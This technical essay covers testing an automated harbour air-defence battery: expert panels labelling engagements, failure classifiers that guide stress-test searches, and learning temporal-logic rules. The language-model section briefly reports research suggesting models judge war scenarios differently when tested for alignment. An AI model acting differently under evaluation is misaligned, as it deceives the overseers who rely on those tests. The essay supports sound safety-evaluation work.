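For the harbour engagement, the simplest protection against hindsight is to stop the replay when the interceptor leaves the launcher. The panel sees the radar and camera picture up to then, along with whatever the commander knew, such as the ferry timetable. It also needs an estimate of the harm expected at that moment, which the simulator can produce by running the rest of the engagement several hundred times using only what was known at launch. The officers label the engagement, watch the rest of the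 replay, and label it again. The team trains on the first set of labels and keeps the second for comparison.

A simulator also lets the team repeat Broude and Levy's experiment on the panel. The team reruns one engagement from the moment of launch with different gusts, so that the wreckage hits the deck in one version and the water in the other. Half the officers see each version. Any systematic difference between the two groups' labels is due to hindsight, because the information available to the battery at launch is the same in both versions.

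Even when the replay is cut short, officers who know that a search program picks out troubled runs will assume that this one ended badly, so the team should mix in unmarked ordinary engagements. It should also hide the learned model's score until the officer has answered. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets with similar civilians on a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets were better calibrated to the strengths and risks of AI, which is encouraging but gives little reason to show officers the score first.

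### What the panel is asked

A yes-or-no label is the easiest to use, but it doesn't separate how bad an engagement was from how bad it has to be to count as a failure. In an invented example, three officers who would accept different numbers of deaths each judge a strike on the headquarters and a strike on the air base. Each strike is expected to kill 60 civilians.

| Officer's limits (headquarters, air base) | Headquarters strike | Air base strike | Worse strike |
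| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 10 | failure | failure | air base |
| 200, 50 | acceptable | failure | air base |
| 500, 100 | acceptable | acceptable | air base |

Some experts agree completely about which strike is worse but give conflicting yes-or-no labels, because they disagree about the threshold for failure. A team that collects only yes-or-no labels from them will train its model on that disagreement, and the label a trace gets will depend on who watched it.

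Comparisons avoid this. An officer watches two traces and says which is worse, and a program finds scores that fit the answers. A common model is

probability that an officer calls A worse than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)),

where *s*A and *s*B are the scores of the two traces. If A scores two points more than B, about 88% of officers should call A worse. Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't say where failure begins, however many the team collects.

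Somebody has to set the threshold for failure separately. The team could rank the traces by score and have the official who answers for the weapon go through them with a legal adviser and mark where failure starts. That would make a named person responsible for the threshold, which averaging anonymous votes would not do.

Comparisons don't remove all disagreement either. The officers in the table agreed because both strikes caused the same number of deaths. Suppose instead that the headquarters strike would kill 200 people and the air base strike 60, and that each officer judges a strike by dividing the deaths by his own limit for that target. The first officer would now find the headquarters strike worse, at 6.7 times his limit against 6 for the air base, while the other two would still find the air base strike worse. The experiment by Statman and colleagues changed only the value of the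 target, so it gives little evidence of how well experts would agree on such trade-offs. These trade-offs are common in the harbour, where a later shot is safer for the ferry and riskier for the base.

Other formats have their own uses:

- A grade, say from 1 to 7, carries more information than yes or no, but one officer's 5 may be another's 3.
- Marking the moment when the engagement went wrong helps engineers find the fault. In the ferry case, one officer may mark the launch and another the minute before, when the battery was already tracking the ferry. Knowing the outcome probably pushes the mark earlier, because warning signs look clearer afterwards.
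- A written reason separates "too dangerous to the passengers" from "it could have waited", so the team can fit a score to each. People may also make up a reason for a judgment they reached some other way.

A sensible mix would be comparisons for most traces, yes-or-no labels on a smaller set to help set the threshold, and, whenever an officer calls something a failure, the moment it occurred and the officer's reason.

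### Which traces to label

Most traces drawn at random show the panel routine engagements. If one engagement in 200 were debatable, a thousand random traces would contain about five debatable ones. Traces found by a search contain far more problematic engagements, but they are a biased sample. If every labelled trace with a ferry in it is a bad one, the model may learn to predict failure whenever a ferry is present.

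In a matched pair, the panel sees the ferry engagement and a version in which the battery waits eight seconds and destroys the drone over empty water. Only the timing differs, so comparing the labels shows how much the timing affected the experts' judgments.

Once the team has a first model, they can ask the officers to label the traces the model is least certain about. This saves the officers' time but never uncovers cases where the model is confidently wrong, so the officers should also label some traces that the model passes.

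The order of the runs also matters, because an officer who has just watched ten alarming runs may find the eleventh mild. Scenario order was one of the two weak effects in the Statman data, so it is worth randomizing the order separately for each officer. Showing a few traces twice, some days apart, measures how often an officer disagrees with himself, which limits how accurately any model can be expected to predict his labels.

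The choice of traces also affects how much the experts agree. They agree about extreme cases, so a team can report excellent agreement by including many of them. It should report agreement on contested traces separately.

### Three votes to two

Suppose five officers watch the ferry engagement up to the launch, and three call it a failure. The team can turn their judgments into a training label in several ways.

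**Majority vote** labels the engagement a failure, just as it would after a five-to-nil vote. The label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all the navy's officers would call this engagement a failure, a new panel of five would reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time. Unstable labels do the most harm to methods that look for a formula fitting every label exactly.

**A reliability model** gives more weight to officers who are usually right. Since nobody knows the right answers, the program starts with the majority verdicts on all the traces, scores each officer against them, recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats this until the numbers settle. Suppose it decides that the three officers who called the ferry case a failure are right 60%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the other two 80% and 90%. Each officer's vote counts as the odds of being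 right, such as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If failure and no failure were equally likely to begin with,

odds of failure = (1.5 × 1.5 × 2.33) / (4 × 9) ≈ 0.15,

which is a probability of about 13%. The model has overruled the majority.

That is useful if the three officers were careless or misread the radar display. But the method treats all disagreement as error. If the three are consistently stricter about risk to passengers than most of the other labellers, the method will rate them as unreliable because they are outnumbered. In a pool with many American officers and a few Israelis, the Israelis' lower tolerance for civilian deaths could look like poor accuracy.

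**Keeping the split** gives the trace a label of 0.6. The model then learns to predict what share of officers would call an engagement a failure, and the official who sets the threshold can decide that 40% is enough to put a trace in *E*. This option keeps the most information of the three, but it doesn't record why the officers disagreed. The two dissenters may have feared that a second drone was close behind, a factual question the team can check against the sensor record, or they may have thought the risk worth taking. A label of 0.6 could also come from five officers who were all unsure.

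| Method | Label for the ferry case | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | failure | that the panel nearly went the other way |
| Reliability model | 13% chance of failure | that the strict officers may not be mistaken |
| Keeping the split | 0.6 | whether they disagreed about facts or values |

Whichever method the team uses, it should store each officer's vote and reason, because it can calculate all three labels from them later but can't recover the votes from a label. The officers should vote alone before they talk, so that the senior officer doesn't sway the others by speaking first. They should then discuss the case, since a panel verdict requires a full review. If the two dissenters change their minds on learning that no second drone was near, the label was 0.6 because the briefing hadn't made that clear.

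### Could language models do the labelling?

Expert judgments are slow to collect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based the 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH* on real conflicts, and each scenario took three to five hours of checking and expert annotation. A language model could label thousands of traces overnight if the simulator described each one in text.

Models can recall the rules. The best model tested in *ARMOR 2025* answered 95.4% of its 519 multiple-choice questions correctly. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage, but the correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions without applying them to the case. The team also had several reviewers check some of the questions and removed those the reviewers disagreed on, but a navy needs a panel for disputed cases.

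Li and colleagues came closer to the labelling task. They had five models judge the legality of plans for 27 scenarios and compared the results with a consensus of human experts. The models matched the experts 88.9% of the time on average with a checklist written by specialists in military law, and 71.1% without it. The share of lawful plans that they judged unlawful rose from 6.2% to 20.0%.

The models missed about 16% of the violations with the checklist and about 37% without it. The paper doesn't report these rates, but they follow from its figures, which imply 13 lawful plans and 14 unlawful ones. Missing a violation is the more worrying error for a failure specification, because a search steers away from missed failures. The sample is tiny, and stronger models have come out since the tests in early 2026.

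The checklist defined proportionality as a specific comparison of advantage and harm based on past cases. The lawyers had therefore already decided what counted as disproportionate, which was much of the difficult work, and the models then checked each plan against that definition. This is a good use for a model, but the navy still needs the same lawyers.

Models vary in how much civilian harm their choices allow, much as people do. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, three models chose attacks whose simulated civilian casualty values averaged between 17.6 and 28.4, depending on the model. The average across models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models were choosing targets, not labelling attacks by others, but a similar drift in a labeller's tolerance would be a problem.

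*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions, and in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the possibility stated in its title. If the same is true of labelling, a model that agreed with the panel in a trial might not do so once the real work began.

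Having several models vote would not fix this. Li and colleagues settled their legal scores by a majority of three models, which discards disagreement among the models, just as it does among officers. Models that share a mistake will also agree on it, so 80% agreement among models can't substitute for 80% agreement among officers.

Language models are probably best used for factual checklist questions, such as whether the battery had the ferry on its radar and whether a later shot was available. Officers can check a random sample of the answers and spend the rest of their time on the contested traces. More capable models should make fewer factual errors, but they won't settle how much risk to the passengers is too much, since the experts in the Statman study disagreed about that even though they knew the law.

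## Training a failure classifier on the labels

The most direct way to generalise from the officers' labels is to train a failure classifier, a model that gives a trace, or a single moment in one, a failure score between 0 and 1. In the closest published precedent, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) trained a classifier on people's judgments of simulated traffic and used it to steer adaptive stress testing. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) lists the paper under a 2021 robotics conference, so the work is older than its 2023 date suggests.

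### Labelling danger on a simulated highway

Adaptive stress testing normally rewards each step by the log-probability of the disturbance, which is easy to calculate for a gust of wind. But the simulated drivers in this experiment made interdependent, discrete choices, such as changing lane or braking, so there was no obvious formula for how likely a combination was. Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped the likelihood term and looked for something else to reward.

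The first attempt used the car's own estimates of how good each action was. Huang and colleagues had earlier defined a state as critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one. This definition produces both false positives and false negatives. A car with vehicles on both sides and a safe gap ahead has one good action and several terrible ones, so its state counts as critical even though nobody is in danger. If a car will crash whatever it does, no action is much better than the rest, so the definition misses the danger. In the search, it did little better than a simple reward based on the gap to the vehicle ahead.

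The same objection would apply to a weapon. If the battery's software gives no weight to the ferry, it may assign almost the same value to firing now as to firing in eight seconds, and its estimates would not mark the moment as important.

So the researchers turned to human judgment:

1. They generated runs by random simulation and by a search with the simple reward, which produced more dangerous moments.
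2. They cut the runs into separate states, and people labelled each state dangerous or safe.
3. They balanced the training set so that it held similar numbers of each.
4. They trained a neural network to predict the label from the actions of the car and the vehicles around it, and from the positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles.

The paper doesn't report who the labellers were or how many labels they gave, only that performance levelled off at a manageable number.

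Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which for a label *y* and a score *p* is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

Du and Driggs-Campbell used labels of 0 and 1, but the formula also works for split votes. If three of five officers call an engagement a failure, *y* is 0.6 and the loss is lowest when *p* is 0.6.

Their network was Bayesian, meaning that it has a range of plausible values for each internal weight instead of a single one. Each pass through the network draws new weights, so the same state gets a slightly different score each time. The mean of these scores is *μ* and their variance is *σ*². Both go into the reward:

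| When | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The run ends in a collision | 0 |
| The run reaches the time limit without one | −∞ |
| Any earlier step | (1 − *σ*²)*βμ* + *σ*²*h*(*s*) |

Here *h*(*s*) is the gap-based measure, and *β* is a constant that brings the two terms to a similar size. The formula is meant to rely on the classifier where its passes agree and on the gap where they don't. As printed, *h* is the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would reward wide gaps, so the code presumably used its negative or something similar.

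If the −∞ is taken literally, every run without a collision ranks last, whatever its scores along the way. The classifier therefore mostly affects how the search ranks collisions. Because the step rewards add up, a crash after a long stretch of dangerous driving outranks a sudden one.

A harbour classifier would need the history of the engagement up to that moment as input, not just a snapshot. Each label also has to be attached to the right moment. If a team copied the label for a whole engagement onto every second of it, the classifier would learn that the quiet minutes before the drone appeared were dangerous. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which predicts failures of simulated robots and vehicles, avoids this by training its failure output only on the last step of each run. For the ferry case, training on the moments that the officers marked would work better, because the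 mistake came before the end.

### More violations before the crash

The test used a three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. The system under test was a controller that had learned to drive fast without hitting anything. A tree search chose the actions of the eight vehicles nearest to the controller's car. Each of the eight had five possible actions, so there were 390,625 combinations at every step.

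Du and Driggs-Campbell used RSS, the written rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign fault, to compare how badly the car had driven before the crashes. In one starting configuration, the median share of states in which the car broke those rules rose from 21% with the gap-based reward to 32% with the classifier. In the other, the distribution also shifted towards more violations.

This evidence is thin because it comes from two starting configurations and one controller. But the comparison was fair, and if anything it favoured the baseline, because the search never received RSS as a reward and the gap ahead is a large part of what RSS measures.

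People also labelled the states in the crashes that the searches had found, and saw more danger in those from the classifier's search. As the researchers acknowledge, the search was optimising for this, so the result is little evidence that the classifier captured anything beyond its labellers' opinions. It is some evidence that the search did more than find states that the classifier scored wrongly, because in that case the scores would have risen without people seeing more danger.

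There is no equivalent of RSS for excessive harm, but a weapon team could approximate an independent check by having a second panel judge the traces. The members of this panel would have given no training labels and would not know which search produced each trace.

### Guide and verdict

Throughout the experiment, *E* contained only collisions. The classifier was a guide, meaning that it steered the search but did not determine which runs had failed. A learned model is the verdict when its output determines which runs failed.

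The ferry case involves no collision, so a navy can't copy this whole design. It could use the classifier's output in *E*, for example by counting a trace as a failure if its learned score reaches a threshold. The classifier would then both guide the search and decide which traces are failures. Alternatively, the panel could decide, but a search may run a hundred thousand engagements and a panel can review perhaps a few dozen in a day, so the panel would have to work from a shortlist.

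*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) developed this method for systems that are hard to run many times. One was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to find one fall. The researchers trained a predictor to estimate the chance of a fall from the starting pose alone. They then drew 10,000 poses, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this with fresh poses until it fell. The median search took 33 runs. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 runs, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

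Training such a predictor takes many examples of failure, but the fully trained humanoid rarely failed. Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in its training, when it fell more often. A navy could likewise have the panel label engagements from early versions of the battery's software. This works only if the finished version fails in similar ways, and a software update may well introduce a new kind of failure.

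Only an actual fall counted as a failure, so a wrong prediction wasted one run but never entered the results. The guide can also help measure how often the system fails. If guidance makes a starting pose 20 times as likely to come up in testing, the team counts a fall from that pose as a twentieth of a fall. Even with a poor guide, the estimate is right on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of being selected. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid runs with the guide, and 510,000 without it, to get reliably within a factor of three of the true rate. With too few runs, however, a guide that scores some failures far too low will often make the system look safer than it is.

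Researchers still use this division of labour. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Each simulated attempt to pick up an object counted as a success if the robot lifted it. After each attempt, they retrained a small predictor on all the results so far and used it to help choose the next scene, with a preference for scenes unlike the earlier ones. One model, GR00T-N1.6, failed in 35.6% of random scenes and 65.3% of the chosen ones. It failed in 36.5% of scenes chosen for variety without the predictor, so almost all of the increase came from the predictor.

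The 65.3% is the failure rate among the cases the search selected, and the robot itself was no worse than before. A weapon team would likewise be wrong to report the failure rate among its shortlisted engagements as the battery's failure rate. Kanwal and colleagues also found that a single decision tree, one type of predictor, sometimes concentrated on the dominant kinds of failure, while averaging many trees gave a better spread. The spread matters because a panel learns little more from watching fifty versions of one ferry incident than from watching one.

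The example most similar to the harbour case comes from testing a drone autopilot. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small network to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle, then ran the layouts predicted to be riskiest in a detailed simulator. On average, 42% of the chosen tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of random tests. The predictions transferred less well to missions with different flight paths, so there is reason to doubt that a classifier trained on one harbour would work at another.

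These three guides make their predictions from the starting conditions, before the run. That saves simulation time, but the predictions go out of date when the software changes. Xu and colleagues reran recorded tests with the finished versions of three simulated agents, and between 2% and 10% of the outcomes changed. A panel's label on a trace lasts longer because it describes what the battery did rather than predicting what it would do. So it makes sense to train the main classifier on completed traces and, if simulation is slow, to add a second predictor for choosing which engagements to run.

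### When the network's passes disagree

The reward in the driving experiment is meant to give the classifier less weight when it is uncertain, but the classifier always keeps at least 75% of the weight because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The variance reaches 0.25 only if half of the passes return 0 and half return 1.

| Scores from repeated passes | *μ* | *σ*² | Weight on the classifier |
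| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.4, half 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 84% |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the third row, the network's output gives no indication of whether the state is dangerous, but its score still gets more than five times the weight of the gap. Replacing *σ*² with 4*σ*² would fix the scale, making the weights in the table run from 100% down to zero.

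Rescaling wouldn't make *σ*² a good measure of uncertainty. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which uses learned models to choose robot tests, makes well-calibrated uncertainty a key requirement for such models. Du and Driggs-Campbell don't report checking the calibration of theirs. The passes can all give similar wrong predictions, particularly in situations unlike any in the training set. *σ*² also doesn't measure disagreement among the experts. The first row of the table could be an engagement on which the officers split three to two and the network learned that split perfectly.

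The choice of fallback when the classifier's weight drops also matters for the harbour. On a highway, the gap to the vehicle ahead is a sensible fallback. The obvious counterpart for the battery, the distance between interceptor and ferry, is a poor guide to the danger from falling wreckage. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues instead used a network that tends to predict a higher chance of failure for starting poses far from its training data, so the search tests those poses rather than avoiding them. This approach suits a weapon better, provided that the panel decides whether each engagement failed, because the panel ought to see unfamiliar engagements.

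### What the likelihood term was for

Replacing the likelihood term had a drawback. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, explain that the term limits how hostile the simulated surroundings can be. Without it, nothing in the highway experiment discouraged eight drivers from working together against one car. The collisions may have involved both worse driving by the car and traffic that no car will ever meet. RSS can't detect unrealistic traffic. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models, also using a learned safety classifier to judge failures. They found that optimising for unsafe output alone produced less likely inputs.

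A harbour test could keep both terms and reward each step with

log *p*(*x* | *s*) + *βμ*.

The constant *β* sets how much less likely a disturbance can be, in exchange for a higher danger score, before the search rejects it. With *β* = 2, raising the score from 0 to 0.9 adds 1.8 to the objective, enough to offset the disturbance being about six times less likely. The first term can cover only disturbances whose likelihood the team can measure, so the enemy's tactics would again have to be handled separately.

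Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA, also worry about any learned guide that testers who build their expectations about failure into the search may never find the failures they didn't expect, which makes the test less independent. A classifier trained on officers' labels consists entirely of such expectations. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain random testing alongside the guided kind as a safeguard, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. But random testing rarely finds rare failures. For a navy, the separate search for breaches of the written prohibitions is a better safeguard, because it doesn't rely on a learned score.

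### One failure in a thousand

The difference between guide and verdict is largest when failures are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary harbour engagements is a failure in the panel's judgment. A classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which would be a very good result on such a subjective question. Over 100,000 engagements, it produces these numbers:

| Panel verdict | Flagged | Passed |
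| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable (99,900) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Of the 2,088 engagements the classifier flags, 90 are failures, or about 4%. If its flags were treated as final verdicts, 96% of the failures reported to the contractor would be false alarms. The flags are still very useful for choosing which traces the panel should watch, because the panel would find one failure for every 23 flagged traces, compared with one for every 1,000 traces chosen at random.

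The classifier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%, without missing more failures, for half of its alarms to be correct. No panel is consistent enough to supply the labels for training such a classifier, given how widely Statman and colleagues' experts differed.

Published guides show the same pattern, but their failures were all physical events that the simulator could check. The figures for Xu and colleagues come from ranking candidates by the average score of ten models, and they exclude failures already in the training records.

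| System under test | Failure rate without the guide | Failure rate among chosen tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm, GR00T-N1.6 (Kanwal and colleagues) | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| Self-driving toy car (Xu and colleagues) | 12.8% | 24% |
| Drone autopilot (Shrinah and colleagues) | about 10% | 42% |
| Humanoid (Xu and colleagues) | 6.6% | 43% |
| Parking car (Xu and colleagues) | 1.4% | 13% |

Even in the bottom row, the guide multiplied the yield about ninefold, but seven out of eight chosen tests were not new failures. A common measure of accuracy can be high even when most flagged cases are not failures. On the parking task, a single model from Xu and colleagues gave a random failure a higher score than a random success 82% of the time, but its precision, the share of flagged cases that really fail, averaged only about 12% over the range of thresholds. A contractor who offers a classifier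 to a navy should have to report its average precision.

Training on balanced classes, as in the driving experiment, makes the problem easy to overlook. In a test set that is half failures, about 98% of the harbour classifier's flags would be correct, but only because the mix of cases has changed. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a real case in which fewer than 1% of a language model's sentences were toxic and the researchers added paraphrases to balance the training set. Their classifiers were right on more than 99% of the harmless sentences and 76% of the toxic ones. If 1% of ordinary output were toxic and the false-alarm rate were 1%, only about 43% of the flagged sentences would be toxic.

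Balancing also inflates the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, among all the traces that get 0.9, about 90% are failures. A classifier trained on equal numbers of failures and acceptable engagements can be calibrated only for a world in which half of all engagements fail. The correction is

true odds of failure = odds given by the score × odds of failure in ordinary engagements.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by the ordinary odds of failure, 1 to 999, gives odds of about 0.009, or a 0.9% chance that the engagement is a failure. The score would have to reach 0.999 for that chance to be 50%.

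This correction never changes the order of the traces, so a guide that only ranks them doesn't need it. Balancing may help the guide, because a network trained on one failure per thousand examples can score well by always predicting "acceptable". A verdict needs the correction because it depends on a threshold. Any reward that adds the score to another term also needs it, because an inflated *μ* leads the search to accept less likely disturbances than *β* was meant to allow.

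The formula assumes that the failures in the training set resemble those in ordinary use, but traces from a search may not. A search also changes the proportion of failures. If 1 in 10 of the traces it reached were a failure, then at the same error rates, 83% of the traces the classifier flagged would be failures. But a search that follows high scores also leads to the classifier's false alarms, so the false-alarm rate would rise above 2%.

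The team can easily measure the false-alarm rate by having the panel review a thousand ordinary traces, of which the classifier should flag about 20. It can't measure the 90% detection rate this way, because those thousand traces would contain about one failure. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, faced a similar shortage because they could run real robots only a few times. They used some of those runs to test situations that their predictor had marked "not fail", choosing ones far apart from each other and from those already tried, and retrained the predictor after each run. A panel could do the same with the 97,912 engagements that the harbour classifier passes, ten of which are failures.

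## Inferring a temporal-logic rule from labelled engagements

A failure classifier can rank harbour engagements, but the contractor can't tell from its score which rule the battery broke. The contractor can instead learn the rule itself as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. A program looks for a formula that the accepted engagements satisfy and the failures violate. Officers and lawyers can read the formula, and a program can search for new engagements that violate it.

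### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". They apply to a trace divided into moments, such as seconds.

| Operator | When it is true | Harbour example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | The condition holds at every moment from now on | Always, if the battery fires, no ferry is below the drone |
| Eventually | The condition holds now or at some later moment | Eventually, the drone falls |
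| Next | The condition holds one moment later | If the operator orders a stop, the battery is holding fire at the next moment |
| Until | The second condition comes true at some point, and the first holds at every moment before that | The battery holds fire until the drone has passed the ferry |

The "until" in the last rule is easy to get wrong. If the drone turns back before it reaches the ferry, a battery that sensibly holds its fire throughout still violates the rule, because the drone never passes the ferry.

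Signal temporal logic, which some of the written driving rules described earlier use, works with measurements and time limits. Every formula in it has a robustness, and the calculation starts from simple comparisons:

- A comparison such as "distance is at least 100" scores the distance minus 100.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

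Suppose a learned rule for acceptable engagements has two parts joined by "and". Wreckage must always land at least 100 metres from any vessel, and the interceptor must eventually, within 20 seconds of launch, come within 5 metres of the drone. In the ferry engagement, wreckage lands on the deck, which scores 0 − 100 = −100. The interceptor passes 1 metre from the drone, which scores 5 − 1 = 4. Because the parts are joined by "and", the rule's robustness is the smaller score, −100, and the engagement is a failure.

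If the battery waits eight seconds and the wreckage lands 260 metres from the ferry, the wreckage part scores 160 and the interceptor part scores 4, so the robustness is 4, the lower of the two. A search starting from this run would first look for ways to make the interceptor miss, because the wreckage doesn't affect the robustness until its score drops below 4. The formula states the rule correctly, but its robustness gives a metre of interceptor accuracy the same weight as a metre of clearance from a ferry.

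### Fitting a formula to a fixed set of traces

The simplest way to learn a formula is to write a template with a blank in it, such as "wreckage always lands at least *d* metres from any vessel", and let a program fill in the blank. If the officers called an engagement a failure when wreckage landed 0, 40 or 70 metres away and accepted it at 130 and 200 metres, any *d* above 70 and up to 130 fits every label. The program therefore has to choose among these values by some other principle, such as leaving the widest margin on both sides.

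Suppose the officers also accept an engagement in which wreckage lands 15 metres from an empty barge. No value of *d* now fits all the labels, so the template has to change. *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) describes a method that also learns the formula's structure from the data. It builds a decision tree in which each question is a short formula from a fixed list, such as "this measurement is always above a threshold during this time window". The program tries the questions with different thresholds and windows, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the process in each branch. This doesn't guarantee the best possible tree, but finding that would generally take too long.

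In the harbour, the tree might first test whether wreckage always lands at least 100 metres from any vessel and, if not, whether the vessel is empty throughout. The tree then translates into a formula that an officer can check: wreckage always lands at least 100 metres away, or the vessel is always empty.

A formula can also point to a cause. *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (Kong, Jones and colleagues, 2014) describes a rancher who tracks cattle by GPS, some of which stray onto a neighbour's land through a gap in the fence. The template is roughly "a cow that lingers near an unknown point will later be on the neighbour's land", and fitting that point locates the gap. The battery's contractor could use a similar result, such as "if the camera loses the ferry for five seconds, the battery later fires above it".

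### Suspicious ships in a simulated harbour

The best-known test data for these methods come from *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* (Kong, Jones and Belta, 2017), which simulated vessels in a harbour laid out like Boston's. Normal vessels came in from the sea, went through a narrow passage and headed straight for the port. Some of the others turned aside to an island, as a human trafficker might to pick people up. The rest approached a ferry, loitered and went quickly back to sea, as a terrorist might after planting a bomb.

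The program received 50 normal tracks and 25 of each suspicious kind. It began with formulas containing a single condition, fitted their numbers, and combined the better ones with "and" and "or". It penalised length, because a formula as long as the data would explain nothing. The resulting formula was roughly that, at some time in the first 320 minutes, a period begins in which the vessel's *y* coordinate stays above 21.73 from minute 28 to minute 227, and its *x* coordinate stays below 34.51 from minute 308 to minute 313. This formula misclassified 9.5% of the tracks. A version that learned from one track at a time, from a set of 2,000, misclassified 8.85%.

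Later researchers compared their methods on the larger set, which *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) describes as 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous synthetic tracks. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) reports a formula that made no errors and took 12 seconds to learn. The formula is true when the vessel eventually reaches the harbour and stays away from the island during a certain interval.

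That formula contains nothing about trafficking, bombs or the ferry. It works because the researchers drew the suspicious tracks in different places from the normal ones. No expert judged any of the tracks. A trafficker who sailed straight to port would count as normal, while a fishing boat that turned back because of bad weather would count as suspicious. A search that lowered the formula's robustness would return many boats that turned back.

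Later papers no longer explain what the labels originally meant. *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (2024) describes the three groups only by whether the vessels reach the harbour, the island or neither. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, say the data come from a benchmark for marine propulsion systems, although their comparison includes the formula that Kong and colleagues learned from the ferry scenario. A navy that wants its formula to reproduce a panel's judgment should keep the panel's reasons with the labels, so that others can later check whether the formula reflects those reasons.

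### Asking about the trace on which two rules disagree

The methods above use whatever labels exist. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the program chooses what to ask a teacher, the person who answers its questions. Earlier programs of this kind required the teacher to judge whether a whole formula was correct and to supply a counterexample if it wasn't. In this method, the teacher only has to label traces and, if able, answer some questions in plain language.

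The formulas use yes-or-no conditions, such as "the battery fires" or "a ferry is below", instead of measurements. The method works as follows:

1. The teacher labels a starting sample, which was ten traces in the experiments.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the labels. It takes the smallest as its working hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula from the list and looks for a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas and violates the other. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
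4. If it finds such a trace, the teacher labels it. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula on the list that disagrees with the answer.
5. The program repeats this until no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis. It then moves on to larger formulas, up to a set limit.

In Roy and Huang's main example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. The user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery before the next pickup, but can't write this in temporal logic. At one stage, the program compares the right rule with a looser one that only requires a delivery some time after each pickup. It shows the user a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates the looser rule.

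Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with five random starts each. Twenty of the targets allowed free traces, in which any sequence of events is possible. The other 16 belonged to four small simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where the program's questions were limited to traces that could occur there. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs. On average, it needed 6.2 questions beyond the starting sample for free traces and 2.5 in the environments, even though the list sometimes held millions of formulas. A quicker version that stopped when the three top-ranked rivals yielded no question was much less reliable. In the environments, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals.

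These numbers are impressive for a panel whose time is scarce, but the teacher was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. The targets were also small. The largest used three conditions and had size 7, which Roy and Huang measure by counting operators and conditions. The program also knew the size of the target to within one.

By the same count, "never fire above a ferry" has size 4. Adding "unless the drone is attacking" brings it to 6, and "unless the drone is attacking and no later shot would do" brings it to 8, with four conditions. In the experiments, each extra unit of size multiplied the number of formulas by roughly five to ten. One run with a size limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds. A realistic harbour rule is therefore as large as any the method has handled, or larger, and the method can't find a rule that isn't among the formulas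 it generates.

### Hints in plain language

A label shows that a trace is unacceptable but not why, so the program can also prompt the teacher for a hint. The teacher first picks one of five general kinds of problem: something that shouldn't happen, something missing, events in the wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. The program can then prompt for the requirement itself. An officer might answer, "It must never fire while there are people underneath." This answer must be translated into a formula, and Roy and Huang suggest using a language model but didn't test one.

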